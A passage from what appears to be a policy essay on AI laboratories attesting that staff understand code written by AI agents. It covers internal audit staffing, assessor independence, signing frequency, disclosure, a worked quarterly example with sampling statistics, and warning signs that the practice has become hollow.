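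The deadline in clause 3 prevents staff from closing a gap in their understanding in July and counting it as understanding they had in June. Bodkin and colleagues would have auditors note when records made at the time of the work are missing, and keep the agendas, reports and recordings of audit meetings in a system that nobody can alter. The laboratory has to keep its own records too. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives an illustrative audit finding in which a company's ordinary deletion rules destroyed incident records before anyone could investigate.

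Clause 4 bases its definition of a major gap on the accounting term "material weakness." Clause 5 includes contradictory evidence, which makes it harder for a leader to show the board only the favorable reports. Facebook must keep evidence of this kind under its FTC order.

Clause 6, like New York's cybersecurity rule, lets the signer acknowledge a failure, because a leader who could only certify or refuse would be under pressure to treat a serious gap as minor. One major gap in a List A system rules out option (a), regardless of how well the other systems did.

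### Who examines the staff

The examiners in clause 3 could belong to an internal audit function, a team inside the company that checks whether its controls work and reports to the board rather than to the executives whose work it checks. Most large listed companies have one. Schuett reviewed public information about the leading AI developers, and none seemed to have one. Outside directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and executives may tell them what they think the directors want to hear. If the head of research reported that staff understood the training code, an internal auditor could warn the board that the examiners had asked only easy questions.

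Schuett also suggests that whistleblowers could report to internal audit. If an engineer knows that nobody understands a safeguard but a manager wants to release the model anyway, the engineer could alert the board through the auditors without making sensitive details public. However, executives often find informal ways to influence internal auditors, and few people are expert in both auditing and AI.

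Gomez and colleagues compare three ways to staff the function.

| Staffing | In favor | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Employees only | They know the systems, and sensitive code stays inside | Outsiders may think the laboratory is marking its own homework, and some auditors may have helped design what they examine |
| A chief auditor on staff, with outside specialists | Combines inside knowledge with outside expertise and credibility | Responsibility can become unclear, and sharing information safely takes planning |
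| An outside firm only | Quick to set up, with established methods and more visible independence | The firm knows the systems less well, needs the most sensitive information, and may also sell advice |

They think a laboratory has the most flexibility if it employs a chief auditor who can bring in outside specialists. This arrangement also suits tests of understanding, because employees know which code has changed and outsiders may be more willing to fail a team. A laboratory with no auditors could begin with an outside firm. The British bank Monzo did this in 2018 and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024.

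Organization charts and written procedures show examiners how a company intends to work. To find out how it actually works, examiners must be allowed to conduct interviews and read incident records, and often code and logs. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit bureau Equifax had documented its risks and its procedures for handling incidents, but had left known security holes unpatched. A reviewer who read only the documents could have missed this.

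Professional standards distinguish reasonable assurance, which requires enough evidence to support a firm conclusion, from limited assurance, which rests on less. Gomez and colleagues say that METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report relied mainly on the company's answers about detailed assumptions rather than direct inspection of the sensitive evidence behind them. Laboratory leaders who base an understanding attestation on similar answers should state in it that it offers only limited assurance. If secrecy is the obstacle to direct inspection, examiners can read the code in a secure room where they can't copy anything or connect to a network.

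The outside assessor in clause 5 judges whether the examinations were sound. Homewood and colleagues find that the four largest accounting firms know how to run reviews and protect secrets but know little about advanced AI. Specialist firms that evaluate AI models have the opposite strengths, so a joint team may work best. The assessor should not sell the laboratory anything else. The Decoder reported that Anthropic has proposed rules that would require an independent evaluator with no financial ties to the developer, along with a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies can't pick the most lenient one.

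### Who signs and how much they must ask

The chief executive should sign because they can delay a release or hire more staff. But a chief executive with no technical background could sincerely misunderstand the examiners' reports. The head of research is better able to judge the reports but may not have the power to act on them. If each signs a separate copy, neither can later say that the other was responsible.

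A knowledge qualifier is fair to a leader whose staff concealed a problem, but clause 4 also includes gaps that reasonable inquiry would have found, so leaders have to ask. Leaders may object that almost any inquiry looks inadequate after an accident. A regulator or board could reduce that uncertainty by setting minimum steps, such as reading every failure report, sitting in on one examination each quarter and asking internal audit what whistleblowers have reported. Completing these steps should not excuse a leader who ignores a warning sign elsewhere.

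### How often to sign

Companies usually audit high-risk areas about once a year, but AI developers released major models about every 110 days, according to figures that Gomez and colleagues cite. At that pace, a yearly attestation would miss two or three releases, while a quarterly one would cover roughly one release each time.

More frequent examinations take up more of the teams' time. Gomez and colleagues recommend repeating audits within a year only for the areas that change fastest or after serious incidents. Their rapid reviews of unexpected problems take six to eight weeks, and agents could rewrite the system several times in that period. A comprehension audit takes about 45 hours of auditors' time, so examiners could test a single changed system much sooner.

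A sensible compromise would be to sign quarterly, examine every List A system once a year and again after any substantial change, and audit other work at random each quarter. Scheduled examinations encourage what Homewood and colleagues call "review-time behavior", in which staff follow the rules only when they expect a reviewer. An examination just before a major release at least encourages staff to follow the rules when it matters most.

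The laboratory could use automated signals to decide when a system needs an early examination. Bodkin and colleagues suggest measuring how specifically people instruct agents, how often they question them, how long they inspect the output, how much they revise the documentation, and how thoroughly they review code. If a team's output triples while it asks the agents fewer and fewer questions, examiners should visit. But steady figures don't show that staff understand the system, because people can spend as long as ever looking at code they no longer follow.

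### What to publish

Confidentiality encourages staff to speak openly and keeps attackers from learning which safeguards nobody understands. The World Association of Nuclear Operators keeps the results of its power plant reviews confidential. A plant may announce that a review took place, but outsiders learn very little from that. Publishing results gives a laboratory a stronger reason to fix its problems but could embarrass it or help its rivals.

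Homewood and colleagues consider giving different readers different amounts of detail. A laboratory could publish which option its leader signed in clause 6, how many examinations it held and how many teams failed. The board, the assessor and any responsible government agency would receive the full lists. The public could compare quarters without seeing the code, but would still have to trust the assessor's word that the laboratory had not made a serious gap sound harmless.

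### What protects candor and what a failure stops

Companies that warned of weak financial controls fared worse when their accounts later proved wrong, and a laboratory leader who acknowledges gaps in staff understanding could face the same problem. Homewood and colleagues point out that a report can help prove negligence in court if it shows that the company knew of a danger and did too little about it. A regulator could therefore protect prompt acknowledgments of such gaps as long as the laboratory meets its repair deadlines, but the protection should not cover harm that the gaps cause.

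Homewood and colleagues also suggest paying bonuses for compliance. For this attestation, paying bonuses for clean results would be a mistake, because the easiest way to get a clean result is not to look for gaps. Bonuses for closing gaps on time would be safer if someone outside the team confirmed that each gap was closed.

When an examination finds failures, a laboratory could carry on as before, delay certain actions until it has fixed the most important failures, or delay them until it has fixed everything. Carrying on as before gives nobody a reason to fix the failures quickly. But if every gap in staff's understanding of a chart-drawing tool held up a new model, managers would soon press the examiners to pass everyone.

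Clause 6 stops only the releases that depend on a List A system that staff don't understand. This could still be very expensive if every training run uses that system. The laboratory may be able to return to an older version that staff understand, and should keep that version ready for as long as possible. Neither step repairs a model already trained with the newer code, so the team must also check whether that model is affected.

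### One quarter worked through

Suppose a laboratory completes 400 contributions between April and June, 40 of which change a List A system. Examiners choose 34 of the 400 at random. Thirty-one pass and three fail. One of the failures involves a tool that draws charts, and another involves a program that books computing time.

The third is in the main training system. In May, agents rewrote the program that restarts training after a crash. The examiners asked whether the program skips or repeats the data it was processing when the run stopped. Three engineers gave two different answers, and none could show which was right. The examiners deliberately crashed a small test run and found that the program repeats the data. The engineers had passed an examination on the whole system in February, but they logged the May rewrite as routine, so it did not trigger another examination.

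Observed failure rate: 3 ÷ 34 = 8.8%

Estimated failures in the quarter: 8.8% × 400 = about 35 contributions

The 95% upper bound, at which 34 random audits would find three or fewer failures only 5% of the time, is about 21.3%.

Chance of 0, 1, 2 or 3 failures at 21.3%: 0.03% + 0.27% + 1.21% + 3.48% = 5.0%

Upper bound for the quarter: 21.3% × 400 = about 85 contributions

The leader can be 95% confident that staff would fail on fewer than about 85 of the 400. Adjusting for the examiners having seen 34 of a fixed 400 lowers that limit by only two or three.

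The sample is much less informative about List A systems, which matter most. It included 4 of the 40 changes to these systems, and 1 of the 4 failed, so the upper bound on their failure rate is about 75%. The laboratory should examine the other 36 changes. This would take roughly 1,600 hours of auditors' time, about as much as the 34 random audits took, so the auditors should begin with changes to the training code.

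The gap in the restart program is major, even if it has not yet damaged a model. A second program counts how often the model has been trained on each document. If that count were independent, it would reveal repeated data and might make the gap minor. But the agents rewrote the counter too, and it now takes its figures from the restart program, so it would not detect the repetition. The other two gaps are minor because a wrong chart or a double booking does not change a trained model.

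A leader who wanted to hide the problem could publish this:

> Independent examiners have tested our staff's understanding of every List A system this year. In the latest quarter they examined 34 randomly selected contributions, and 91% passed. Every gap now has an owner and a deadline.

Each sentence is true, but most readers would conclude that staff understand the training system. The statement leaves out that agents rewrote part of it after the February examination and that one of the failures was there. It also gives the pass rate without mentioning that the true rate could be as low as 79%.

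An honest leader would sign option (b) and write something like this:

> On June 30, our staff did not understand the program that restarts training after a crash. Agents rewrote it in May, and we wrongly treated the change as routine. We have gone back to the earlier version and paused releases that depend on the new one. We are checking whether repeated data affected any model. In all, 3 of 34 random audits failed, so the failure rate across our 400 contributions could be as high as 21%. By August 31, examiners will test the 36 changes to List A systems that they have not yet seen.

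If only one of 34 random audits fails next quarter, the leader would not have enough evidence to announce an improvement, because examiners would find one failure or none nearly one time in five even if the true rate had stayed at 8.8%. The leader would do better to report that the engineers can now explain the restart program.

### Signs that the practice is becoming empty

Schuett notes a concern that being seen to undergo an outside audit may matter more for a company's reputation than the substance of the audit. The same could be true of internal audits. Similarly, a leader could sign an understanding attestation every quarter without anything else changing. Each of the following signs of this could have an innocent explanation, so a director or assessor should check before drawing a conclusion.

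| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reports a gap for a year | Staff understand nearly everything | Whether new examiners, working separately, give the same grades |
| List C describes the same gap every quarter | The repair is difficult | Who extended the deadline, and what the team has done since the last report |
| An incident occurs in a system that the leader certified | Teams that know their systems also have accidents | What staff said before the incident about how the system could fail |
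| List A gets shorter while AI writes more code | The laboratory has retired old systems | Whether anyone still uses the systems it removed |
| Examiners close more cases without meeting the team | Teams keep better records | A random selection of the closed cases, this time with a meeting |
| Teams take longer to attend | A release kept everyone busy | The slowest teams as well as the average, and whether they were cramming |
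| No release ever waits | No release depended on a major gap | Whether the laboratory can document one decision that an examination changed |

At 34 random audits per quarter, a laboratory would complete 136 in a year. If none failed and the examiners were reliable, the true failure rate would probably be below about 2%. That would be remarkable at a laboratory where agents write most of the code. The absence of failures may instead mean that the examiners have become too friendly with the teams, which is one reason Bodkin and colleagues want to rotate auditors and compare their grades.

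Staff may also know about gaps that they don't mention to examiners. According to Homewood and colleagues, employees stay silent because they fear retaliation, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or worry about breaking confidentiality agreements. Internal audit could survey staff anonymously, asking which List A system they would least like to explain to an examiner. If many employees name a system that the leader has certified as understood, the examiners should test it next.

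The best check on a certification is an incident in the certified system, because the examiners' earlier notes show what staff knew before it happened. Suppose a crash corrupts a training run. If the engineers had told the examiners that this could happen and how they would detect it, the certification may well have been sound. If they had said it was impossible, the leader should correct the certification and find out which other systems the same examiners had passed.
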